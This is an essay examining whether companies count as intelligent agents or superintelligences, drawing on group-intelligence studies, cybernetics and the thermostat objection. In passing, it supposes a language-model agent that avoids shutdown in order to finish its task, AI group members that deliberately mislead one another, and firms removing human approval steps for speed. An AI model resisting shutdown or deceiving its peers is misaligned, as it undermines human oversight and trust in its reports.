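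But the model is unfair in another way, because it doesn't let anyone build on anyone else's ideas. Einstein got much of the mathematics he needed from earlier mathematicians, with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Nobody has run the experiment with ten thousand physicists, so the claim that they would fail is a plausible guess.

A commenter on AISafety.info's article objected that human-level minds, organised cleverly enough, might form a greater mind. This is right in principle. A chess program is a list of simple steps that people could carry out with pencil and paper. If each move took a billion steps, the steps divided perfectly and each person did one a second, 10,000 people would need about 28 hours per move. In a game with no time limit, they could beat any human champion without understanding a single move. So an organisation's quality of thought can exceed that of its members.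 Real companies stay near their members' level because they rely on their members' judgement, and nobody knows how to reduce strategy or physics to a list of simple steps for clerks.

#### Why companies miss what their staff know

According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, and companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. Arbital calls an agent epistemically efficient if nobody can predictably improve on its estimates, and instrumentally efficient if nobody can see a better way to reach its goals. Companies are neither, because outsiders often spot a better strategy than the company's own. A company's share price may be epistemically efficient, but that efficiency comes from the market rather than the company, and the price often drops just after the company has done something stupid.

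*The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", one whose goals conflict with ours) puts some of the blame on corporations' structure. It accepts that corporations are AIs with humans as components, but considers them badly designed ones, good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. Suppose 10,000 workers report through managers who each have ten people directly under them. News from the shop floor takes four steps to reach the chief executive. If each step loses a fifth of the important information, about 41% (0.8⁴) gets through.

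These shortcomings count against calling a company superintelligent, at least at strategy. They are compatible with calling it intelligent, because people also overlook things they know, and no human is efficient in either of Arbital's senses.

### Kasparov against the World

Arbital also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, the leading player of his time, played against anyone who cared to vote over the internet. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. Four young chess stars then had 12 hours to recommend replies, the public had 18 hours to discuss them and vote, and the organisers took 6 hours to check the result. The public's side played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

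The game supports the claim that a group's strength doesn't grow in proportion to its size, because 50,000 people, helped by chess computers and several grandmasters, failed to beat one man.

The game was much closer than the result suggests. The World's tenth move had never been played in a recorded game, and many commentators thought the World stood at least level after it. Later computer analysis proved that the position after move 50 was a draw. The World made its losing mistake on move 54. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game.

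The World's organisation made a great difference. Three years earlier another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten internet voters who had no such panel of advisers. Against Kasparov, 15-year-old Irina Krush, one of the four advisers, collected everyone's suggestions and refutations in a single growing analysis, and voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. The coordination then began to fail. On move 51 voters chose another move over the one she had recommended, by 39% to 34%. On move 58 her recommendation arrived late because of an email mix-up, and a weaker move won by 49% to 44%, though the game was probably already lost.

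One could read the game as evidence that organisation can lift a group well above most of its members, roughly to the level of the best individual alive. That is impressive, but it isn't superintelligence. It is also only one game, and the World could have drawn it by choosing one move differently. It tested only one way of combining people, a public vote, whereas a company would more likely put its best player in charge and have the others check her analysis. The game doesn't show whether such a team would beat a champion, let alone whether teams are better at other work, such as running railways.

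### Measuring the intelligence of groups

Psychologists can study this more systematically, though only in small groups. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the statistical factor behind this pattern is called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups, testing 699 people in groups of two to five. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on five tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip, and also played draughts against a computer.

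A single factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the groups' scores on the five tasks, and for 44% in a second study with 152 groups. These figures need a baseline, because even a factor that captured just one of five unrelated tasks would account for 20%. If every pair of tasks has a correlation of r, the first factor's share is

(1 + 4r) / 5

so a modest correlation of 0.28 is enough to give 42%. Still, the factor was useful. In the first study, its correlation with success at draughts was 0.52.

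The members' own intelligence mattered surprisingly little. Across both studies, the group factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence, which means that the average accounted for about 2% of the differences between groups. The correlation with the intelligence of the cleverest member was 0.19. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions in other people's eyes and when nobody dominated the conversation. This suggested that a group could have an intelligence of its own, much as a group agent can have a view that few of its members share.

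Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed these and later data and found little support for a general factor. They pointed out that groups who make little effort can create the appearance of one. Suppose that the five tasks have nothing in common, but a tenth of the groups are bored and score two standard deviations below the rest on every task. Boredom alone would then produce a correlation of 0.26 between any two tasks and a first factor that accounts for 41% of the variance.

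In *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Bates and Gupta disputed the other finding. In three studies with 312 people, they found that members' IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups.

*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then combined 22 studies, with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a robust general factor, and how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did. This is far more data than anyone had before, but Woolley was one of the researchers, so it isn't an independent check. The general factor now seems fairly likely to be real, but how far it depends on the members' ability is less certain because earlier estimates varied widely.

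A firm result would support Kuipers's claim that a group can be intelligent as a group, though the groups in these studies had at most a few members and worked for a few hours. It wouldn't support Hillis's claim, because a general factor shows that some groups are consistently better than others, not how good any of them are. Six-year-olds also differ in general intelligence, and a general factor among them wouldn't show how intelligent they are.

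### Which people the company has to beat

Whether a company is a superintelligence depends heavily on the comparison class. An aircraft maker without any game-playing software would do roughly as follows.

| Compared with | Designing an airliner | Playing Go |
|---|---|---|
| A median adult | Far better | Far better, if any of its staff play well |
| The best individual | Far better | Worse, unless it employs the champion |
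| The best large group that anyone could recruit | No better | No better |

A large company that can hire specialists looks superhuman at nearly everything compared with a median adult. It outperforms the best individual at a task only when the work can be divided among several people, and otherwise does only as well or worse. Both Good and Bostrom require much more than this of a superintelligence.

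The last row is different because no company of people could do well in it. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat the best large group of experts, which they describe as about the size of a large corporation. A company of that size is one of these groups, so it cannot beat the best of them. The definition therefore excludes existing organisations regardless of what they can do.

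The exclusion isn't quite complete, because the experts have only 2010 technology and a company has today's. A chip design company might well beat 20,000 experts with old computers at designing chips. But it would be no better than they are at most other things, and its success would be due to its better tools.

Software also changes the middle row. Any company can now beat every human at Go by running a program. The arguments about Go and chess therefore apply to a company's people, but they apply to the whole company only if its computers are not counted as part of it. It would be odd to exclude an airline's computers but count Boeing's design software.

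A reasonable rule would be to count only the abilities a company has now, and to treat hiring as a way to acquire more. Under this rule, a bakery can't compose an opera, even if it can afford to hire a composer. If abilities it could hire also counted, anyone with enough money could do anything that people can be hired to do.

### Whether organisations improve themselves

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design better machines. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a LessWrong post by sbenthall, argues that organisations already do something similar. They hire analysts, buy computers and pay for AI research, which makes them better at reaching their goals. The post suggests that if an intelligence that improves itself is dangerous, we should be worrying about organisations whose motives are unlike ours.

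The post quotes an objection from Luke Muehlhauser, who thinks a superintelligence has to be at least as good as people at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals. Organisations aren't usually the best at music, mathematics and the stock market all at once. They also depend on brains that must fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

sbenthall replies that a company's computers are part of it, so it can be the size of a warehouse too. That seems fair. The other reply is that we should judge an intelligence only by the skills its goals require, so an oil company's lack of musical talent doesn't matter. This goes too far. A thermostat has every skill that its goal requires, and by that standard it would be as broadly intelligent as anything could be.

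The first commenters thought that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow. Another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both remarks can be true. If a company's output grows as the 0.9th power of its staff, a company with ten times as many people produces less per person but still 7.9 times as much in total. One participant argued similarly that humanity has done extraordinarily well through centuries of diminishing returns.

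An intelligence explosion depends on whether one improvement makes the next one easier. If a reorganisation makes a company 10% better, and each later one achieves half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and never total more than 20 percentage points. If each reorganisation instead makes the company another 10% better, fifty of them make it about 117 times as good.

Arbital gives a reason to expect the first pattern in companies of people. Nearly all of a company's thinking happens in human brains, whose basic workings it can't change. It can rearrange who talks to whom, but Arbital says attempts to do this tend to bog the company down in bureaucracy. Few companies even try cheap methods, such as an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on questions like whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital suggests that this may be because overconfident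 managers find the answers embarrassing.

That was a good answer to sbenthall when AI research produced little that helped with further AI research, but it is weaker now. Genewein and colleagues say that current systems already speed up AI research and development to some degree, for example by making programming faster, though they can't say whether the effect will grow or fade. An AI developer that uses its own models to build their successors is improving part of its own thinking, if those models count as part of the company, while most other companies only buy the results.

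### Organisations made of AI systems

All of these arguments assume that people do most of an organisation's thinking. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) noted that people were discussing how to automate corporations themselves, as well as the jobs inside them. Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of AI systems as one of four main routes from AGI to superintelligence. Developers might design such groups, or the groups might grow out of a market in which AI systems buy and sell services. Citing List and Pettit, Genewein and colleagues suggest that a fully automated corporation could be a group agent with beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members.

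A company of this kind would meet the "machine-based" requirement in the legal definitions of AI. The last row of the table wouldn't rule it out either, because a group of machines isn't one of the human groups it has to outperform.

The argument about speed changes too. Hiring more people never shortens the sequential part of a job, but faster members do. If each member works k times as fast as a person, the formula becomes

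k / (s + (1 − s)/n)

With a tenth of the work sequential, a thousand members and k = 10, the job goes 99 times as fast instead of 9.9.

Much of the trouble with hierarchies might disappear. Genewein and colleagues say that people need many layers of management because each person can take in so little at a time, whereas an AI chief executive could fairly literally talk to every employee. In the example with 10,000 workers, four steps would become one, and the chief executive would hear 80% of what matters instead of 41%. AI members could also share directly what they learn. An organisation that trains one AI specialist can copy it with its experience and switch the copies off when demand drops. In his essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the ability to copy and merge minds matters more than how clever each one is.

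Arbital's point about self-improvement no longer applies, for the same reason. An automated company could retrain or replace the models that do its thinking, which no company can do with its employees' brains. Genewein and colleagues describe another feedback loop, in which specialisation saves resources, the group uses the saved resources to grow, and a larger group has room for more specialists. They are unsure how much this will matter, because today's AI groups gain more from working in parallel than from real specialisation. The "specialists" in these groups are often the same general model with different instructions.

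This is also why the argument about quality still matters. A thousand copies of an average physicist are all average physicists, and as a group they may do worse than a thousand different average physicists. If three quarters of the variance in the model of the best idea comes from something all the copies share, such as a blind spot in their training, the best idea from ten thousand copies scores 129 on average, compared with 158 for ten thousand independent people. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together. An automated company would get past this limit if each of its members were a better thinker than any human, but its quality would then come from them and not from how they were organised.

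In experiments, teams of AI agents have helped most on tasks that can be split into separate parts. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own test of research tasks. The system worked best on questions that split into separate searches, and it used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than one agent at financial analysis, where the members could look into different things at once. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%.

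These were 2025 models, and better ones may waste less effort on coordination. But the results suggest that replacing people with AI systems doesn't by itself let a group share sequential work. It makes the work faster, an advantage that a single AI system also has.

The group may also fail in new ways. Genewein and colleagues mention cascades of persuasion, in which one member convinces the next of something mistaken and the error spreads through the group, and members that deliberately mislead the others. Human employees, by contrast, differ enough from one another that somebody may object to a mistake.

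Most such organisations will probably be mixed for some time, and human speed will still limit them wherever the work has to wait for a person. If AI systems do 99% of a job a thousand times as fast as people could, and the remaining 1% is a manager's approval at her usual pace, the whole job gets done about 91 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI systems would raise that only to 100 times. The company could go faster by removing the manager's approval, and its competitors would have the same reason to do so.

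## The thermostat objection and where the differences lie

A company made entirely of AI systems would count as an artificial intelligence under most definitions. The case for counting a company of people as one rests on the claim that it senses, decides and acts towards a goal. The usual objection is that a thermostat does this too.

The objection is a reductio ad absurdum. It tries to refute the argument that a company is an artificial intelligence by showing that the same reasoning would make a thermostat one too, which is absurd. If the objection works, a company may still be an AI, but anyone who calls it one needs a different argument.

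A reductio has no force against people who don't find its conclusion absurd, and several of the people who developed these ideas didn't.

### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose in engineering terms. They called behaviour teleological if negative feedback controls it, meaning that the system responds to the gap between its present state and its goal in a way that tends to close that gap. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's unsuccessful wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

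Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of a purposeful machine is a torpedo that seeks its target. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, because it doesn't move towards any particular final condition. They also separated systems that predict from systems that don't. A cat runs to where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to.

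"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions a thermostat, but a thermostat seems to fit its account of teleological behaviour. When the room is at 19.4 °C, 0.6 °C below the set point, the thermostat turns on the heating to close the gap. Whether it qualifies depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. In the paper, only active behaviour can be purposeful, and behaviour is passive if the object only controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does. The device on the wall just closes a contact, so it is arguably passive. The whole heating system, including the boiler, is active and teleological.

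The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, so a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. His more serious complaint, as *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) describes it, was that ordinary causes already explain what such machines do, so talk of purpose adds nothing. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper.

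The complaint about ordinary causes would also apply to people. Ordinary causes presumably explain how a thirsty man's arm moves towards a glass of water, yet he still has a purpose. Taylor's own view was that purposeful behaviour involves a desire and a belief, both broadly understood. He also noted that the thermostat was an old example. Perry had discussed it in 1917 in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*. But Perry's provisional definition of purpose required an action to depend on what the agent expects, which excludes a simple thermostat because it has no expectations.

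### Three beliefs

If purpose involves belief, it matters whether a thermostat can believe anything. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, thought it could. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In his account, it has no beliefs about unrelated matters, such as who won the Battle of Waterloo, or about its own beliefs.

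McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat does little to help anyone understand a single one. But thermostats measure temperature in many ways, and "it believes the room is too cold" applies to all of them. He also found such language useful for repairs. When his house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold, or another wrongly believed the water was. Neither was mistaken, but a valve had stuck, so a controller couldn't turn off the hot water.

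Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the reductio its best-known form. He said that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He openly asserted this without argument, but added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. He also said that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" had beliefs, minds would be everywhere and the theory couldn't explain how a mind differs from a liver.

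In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy denied that he attributed minds to everything. He said we should credit a system with beliefs only if that is the best way to express what we know about it, which excludes telephones and light switches but sometimes includes thermostats. A child can understand that a candle held under a thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system if every set had at most one member, but leaving 0 and 1 out of the system we have would be a mistake.

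This is a good defence of a technical concept. In Carnap's terms, McCarthy gave up some similarity to the ordinary concept of belief to get more fruitfulness, and Searle complained that the result was no longer belief. McCarthy also wrote, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), that belief has a meaning only within approximate theories, so demanding a definition that settles every conceivable case destroys the concept for no good reason. That seems right, but if "it believes the room is cold" is a handy approximation, it gives little support to calling the thermostat intelligent.

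### Dennett's better thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett asked what one would have to add to a thermostat before its beliefs were about anything in particular. An ordinary thermostat has no concept of heat. If an engineer connected the same control box to other equipment, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that something is too F and that it should do K to change that.

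Dennett then improves the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people and an ear so that somebody can tell it how cold the room is. He adds some geography, so it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. Then he gives it more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

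Each addition connects the device's internal states to more things, so there are fewer other jobs it could do unchanged. If a machine looks for shivering people, an engineer can't install it on a train and expect it to control the speed. Eventually the device's states can in practice only be about the heat in this room, although another interpretation always remains possible in principle.

Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat acquires a real representation of the world. A thermostat differs from us in degree, but the difference is so great that understanding a thermostat helps us very little in understanding a person.

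His story shows that small steps lead from a thermostat to something much more like us. Something important can still change along the way, as it does in the small steps from a newborn baby to a judge. Because the steps in his story add several abilities at once, we have to consider each ability separately to find out which ones matter.

### Choosing among means

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agreed with much of Dennett's view but thought its standard for attributing beliefs and goals was too easy for thermostats to meet. Bennett would explain behaviour by beliefs and goals only if they linked episodes that no single mechanism explains. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical accounts for every episode, so there is no reason to mention what the creature wants. If an animal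 instead digs, climbs or gives chase, depending on the situation, its movements may have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food.

A thermostat fails this test because its rule about two temperatures covers everything it does. Bennett accepted that the test is a matter of degree, but said that something can still fall too low to qualify at all.

Counting the means a system has isn't enough. Suppose a heating controller can use a gas boiler or a heat pump. Gas costs 7.2p per unit of energy and the boiler turns 90% of it into heat, so a unit of heat costs 8p. Electricity costs 27p, but the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so its heat costs 9p. The controller therefore uses gas. When electricity drops to 21p, the pump's heat costs 7p and the controller switches. It has two means, but a single rule, to use the cheapest heat, explains all its choices,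 and the same rule would explain them if it had ten heaters.

A chess program also follows one procedure, but no single feature of the board triggers its good moves. All they have in common is that they help it win. Similarly, a bakery whose flour supplier goes bankrupt might find another supplier, buy a mill or bake something else. Saying that the bakery is trying to stay in business captures what these responses have in common better than describing any mechanism would.

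#### Tomasello's agents

The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) also makes choice part of agency. In *Agency and Intentionality*, he describes natural agents as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A simple thermostat has a goal and feedback, but it doesn't decide how to warm the room.

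His later paper, *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), proposes that AI researchers learn from how animal agency evolved. It holds that species on the line leading to humans used a series of "qualitatively distinct" architectures of increasing complexity. On this view, there may be real breaks between kinds of agent, even though each kind evolved from the one before.

Reports conflict on what Tomasello thinks about thermostats. You On AI Field Guide's *Goal-Directed Agency* says he considers thermostats simple goal-directed agents, while language models only respond to stimuli. The same website's *Michael Tomasello* instead groups language models with thermostats, as things unlike biological agents. The abstract of his later paper mentions neither thermostats nor language models, so it would be unwise to rely on either account.

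A language model that answers one question and stops has no feedback, so in that respect a thermostat is more like a goal-directed system. But Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency* attributes to Tomasello the view that AI systems that can perceive and act might become goal-directed. A language-model agent that runs a program's tests, reads the errors, changes the code and runs the tests again is closing the gap between the current state and a goal. While the task lasts, it meets the 1943 definition of teleological behaviour and also chooses its means.

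### Predicting with a world model

A simple thermostat reacts to the current temperature without working out what the temperature would be if it did something else. A system with a world model can predict the results of actions it hasn't yet taken. The term "world model" needs defining, because *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use it for video generators and various other models.

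A 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seems to show that thermostats have models too. The title of their paper is "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

The theorem concerns a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of these always responds to the same state in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

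*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the original proof shows less than the original paper's title claims. It covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex", and a good regulator might be more complex than it has to be. Under the 2025 paper's replacement theorem, every good regulator has a model, but the model may be trivial.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a thermostat has a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, but this kind of model can contain very little. Wooldridge's thermostat has no memory and follows only two rules. Those rules contain no information about what would happen if the heating stayed off on a cold day, so they aren't a world model.

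#### Agents with many goals to meet

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved, under several conditions, a stronger result about a smaller class of systems.

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities governing it never change. There are at least two actions.
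- The agent follows a fixed rule, without randomness, that takes a goal and the history so far and gives an action.
- The agent is competent at every goal made up of at most n steps, where n is greater than 1. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability p, this agent achieves it with probability at least (1 − δ)p, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

The goals can be sequences or alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

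Richens and colleagues show how to recover a model of the environment from such an agent's choices. Suppose a boiler lights on 80% of attempts. A robot has to make 100 attempts and chooses beforehand whether success means that at least k of them work or that fewer than k do. A competent robot picks the first when k is 60 and the second when k is 95. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly what success rate for the boiler is implicit in its policy.

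If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, the error in the recovered model is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, and at most 0.06 for one that can handle 101. So an agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate model. When n is 1, the formula divides by zero and sets no limit. Richens and colleagues also prove that agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, however well they perform.

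People can in a sense give a thermostat many goals by turning its dial, but each goal has only one step. They can't tell it to warm the bedroom and then the kitchen, or to call the engineer if that fails. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a thermostat has a world model.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to companies either, since no company sees the whole of its market. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement that an agent see its whole environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model. But nobody has shown that a bakery is competent across the required range of goals. It is easier to show directly that the bakery has a model, because its managers write down what they expect to happen if they cut the price.

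World models may still seem too grand a thing to look for in a heating controller, until one sees how small they can be. A controller could use this rule to predict the temperature in an hour's time:

next T = T + 0.1 × (outside temperature − T), plus 3 if the heating is on

When it is 18 °C in the room and 8 °C outside, the rule predicts 20 °C with the heating on and 17 °C with it off. The rule is one line of arithmetic, but it is a world model because it predicts the result of an action the controller hasn't taken.

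### Learning

Chollet and Wang both make learning essential to intelligence, which excludes a simple thermostat but not one that learns. So learning doesn't separate companies from all thermostats.

Requiring learning for agency also excludes too much. Someone with severe amnesia may remember nothing from one hour to the next, but she can still make tea for a visitor. And if an agent had to be still learning, a chess program would stop being an agent when its developers ended its training, although it would play exactly as before. Learning seems to belong in step 2 of the argument, which is about intelligence, and not in step 1.

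Companies vary a great deal here. One whose experienced staff leave without writing anything down may have to learn the same lesson twice.

### Being wrong

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a system represents the world only if it can also misrepresent it. He began with very simple devices. A course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi uses his example of a compass. The needle is about magnetic north in a thin sense, because magnetic north makes it point that way.

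Whether the thermostat in McCarthy's candle example is wrong depends on what its state means. One could equally say that it means "too hot", which is false because the room is cold, or "it is hot at the sensor", which is true. Dretske discussed the same puzzle about bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which normally guide them away from water containing oxygen that would kill them. A bar magnet held nearby may make them swim the wrong way and die. They have either misjudged where the safe water is or correctly followed the local magnetic field, and nothing inside them determines which description is right.

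Dretske thought that a system gets closer to real misrepresentation when it can detect the same thing in several ways and can learn new ones. In such a system, no single signal is a good candidate for what its state represents. The eye and ear on Dennett's thermostat bring it closer to being such a system.

Even a cheap thermostat can be made somewhat harder to fool if it has three thermometers and uses the middle reading. With a candle under one of them, the readings might be 35, 19 and 19 °C, and the thermostat would use 19. Fooling it would take two candles. The thermostat's state might still represent only the middle reading rather than the room's temperature, but it is harder to confuse with the state of any one sensor.

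The bakery's forecast of 1,000 loaves is plainly wrong if only 800 sell. The forecast gets its meaning from the managers who wrote it, much as the thermostat's "too hot" gets its meaning from the people who made and use it. But the managers are part of the company, while the manufacturer isn't usually counted as part of the thermostat.

### Several goals and something to lose

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, says that natural agents behave coherently over long periods while balancing competing objectives. A simple thermostat has no competing objectives.

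It is easy to give a thermostat a second goal. A controller might score each hour by how far the room is from 20 °C plus how much the fuel costs, and choose the heating plan with the lowest total. It then weighs comfort against money, though one could also describe the total as its single goal. A chess program has only one goal, to win, and is a much more impressive agent than the controller, so the number of goals doesn't seem to matter much by itself. Companies balance goals differently from the controller, since their sales staff and accountants have to bargain over them and there may be no formula.

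A more fundamental difference seems to be that a thermostat has no stake in its own survival. Barandiaran and his colleagues hold that an agent's goals must be its own, and that a living thing gets its goals from what it needs to stay alive. A bacterium falls apart if it can't find sugar, but a thermostat is in no danger when it fails to heat the room. *From Maps to Metabolism* cites related accounts in which real agency must be grounded in metabolism, the chemical activity by which living things maintain themselves.

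If that requirement is literal, it excludes the company along with the thermostat, because only the company's members eat. A looser version covers any system that has to keep renewing itself to exist. A bakery with £60,000 in the bank that loses £500 a day will run out of money in 120 days, so it has something to lose in roughly the way the bacterium does.

But some companies don't try to survive. Partners may set up a company to build one bridge and dissolve it when the bridge opens. It can hire people, change its plans and sue its suppliers as well as a bakery can, so it would be strange to deny that it is an agent just because its success brings about its end. Conversely, a language-model agent might avoid a shutdown because it can't finish a task once it is off. It would then be trying to survive in order to finish the task, even though its existence wouldn't depend on how the task went.

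### A thermostat that questions its setting

The management theorist Chris Argyris used the thermostat to explain how organisations learn. In what he called single-loop learning, an organisation only corrects its errors, like a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room drops below 68 °F (20 °C). In double-loop learning, the organisation also questions the aims and policies behind what it does, as a thermostat would if it could ask why it was set at 68 °F. He thought organisations were usually much better at single-loop learning.

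A bakery that bakes less when it has bread left over is correcting an error. If it asks whether it needs full shelves until closing time, it is questioning the policy that produced the error.

A thermostat could do something similar without being very clever. Suppose it lowers its set point by one degree each week until somebody turns it back up, then returns to the last setting that nobody changed. If it starts at 68 °F and somebody objects at 65 °F, it settles on 66 °F. It has found that 68 °F wasn't necessary, but only by pursuing another goal, to burn as little fuel as people will tolerate, and it never changes that goal.

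Most companies are in a similar position. If the bakery gives up bread and rents out its building, it has changed its business but may still be trying to make money for its owners. Few systems revise their highest goal, and it isn't clear what reasons they could base the change on. The company does have a procedure for trying, since its owners can vote to put employees' jobs before profit, for example, whereas somebody would have to rebuild the thermostat.

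### The ladder

We compare six systems on all seven points. The learning thermostat records how long the house takes to warm up. The building controller uses a fixed world model like the one above to compare heating plans for the next day, weighing comfort against cost. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. We assume the company is well run.

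| | Chooses means | World model | Learns | Can be wrong | Several goals | Stake in survival | Revises goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | No | No | No | Arguably | No | No | No |
| Learning thermostat | No | A little | A little | Arguably | No | No | No |
| Building controller that plans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Two | No | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Yes | In training | Yes | No | No | No |
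| Language-model agent | Yes | Partly | Within a task | Yes | Yes | No | Only lesser ones |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |

Some of these entries are debatable, but they show that the systems don't fall into a simple order. The building controller is ahead of the learning thermostat on means and prediction but behind it on learning, and AlphaZero has fewer goals than the controller. Ranking all six systems would require weighting the columns, and universal intelligence showed how much can depend on the weights.

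Most columns show differences of degree. A model can be more or less accurate, and a system can learn more or fewer things. The best candidate for a difference in kind is between systems that only react and systems that compare actions before taking one. Behaviour alone may not reveal this difference, because a long enough table of thresholds could copy the building controller in any finite set of situations. But if someone insulates the walls, an engineer can correct one number in the controller's model and all its plans will change to suit, whereas the engineer would have to rewrite the table of thresholds row by row.

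The two systems work differently, and adding more thresholds to the table won't change that. But the difference is small, because one line of arithmetic is enough to turn the first kind of system into the second, and even a heating controller can be of the second kind.

A stake in survival may be another break, but it doesn't follow intelligence. A bacterium has one and AlphaZero doesn't.

Almost any of the seven conditions excludes the simple thermostat and keeps the company, though it is doubtful whether the ability to be wrong does. Excluding all three heating devices is much harder. Having a stake in survival and revising goals are the only conditions that do so on their own, and both also exclude AlphaZero, which is as clear a case of artificial intelligence as any in the table. Requiring a system both to choose means and to learn also excludes all three devices, but an engineer could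 build a heating controller that does both.

The company also does well in the table because it contains people. A family with a simple thermostat can choose between lighting a fire and putting on jumpers, predict a cold night, learn from last winter's bill and decide that 18 °C is warm enough. If the family and its thermostat were treated as one system, they would get much the same entries as the company. Much of the difference between the table's first and last rows therefore comes from comparing a device on its own with an organisation that includes people.

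### Judging the responses

Accepting that a thermostat is an agent does no harm if "agent" is a tool for engineers, as it is for Russell and Norvig. But calling a company an agent then adds very little, because nobody doubted that companies use feedback to pursue something.

People who reject the definition, as Searle would, can easily exclude the thermostat, but they may have to exclude the company as well. Searle imagined a man in a locked room who follows English rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers are perfect, though he understands no Chinese, and Searle denied that the man and his rule books together understood it either. He thought that understanding needs something with the causal powers of a brain. A company has people and rules but no brain of its own. List can say that a company has beliefs because he is a functionalist, who asks what a state does and not what it is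 made of. But functionalism also made the thermostat a candidate. Anyone who wants to include the company and exclude the thermostat on principle needs a criterion that is less strict than Searle's but stricter than functionalism alone.

The best way to distinguish thermostats from agents and intelligent systems is to add a condition that has some merit apart from excluding thermostats. For agency, the condition could be that a system compares possible actions by their predicted results. That marks a real difference in how systems work, and anything much stronger would be hard to justify. For intelligence, the best condition is learning. On those conditions a simple thermostat is neither an agent nor intelligent, and AlphaZero is both, if its training counts. A company is both when its own procedures, and not just one clever manager, do the planning and learning. The building controller is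 an agent but not intelligent, because it compares predicted results but doesn't learn. Anyone who rejects that result would have to explain what the controller lacks that a chess program has, apart from a harder problem.
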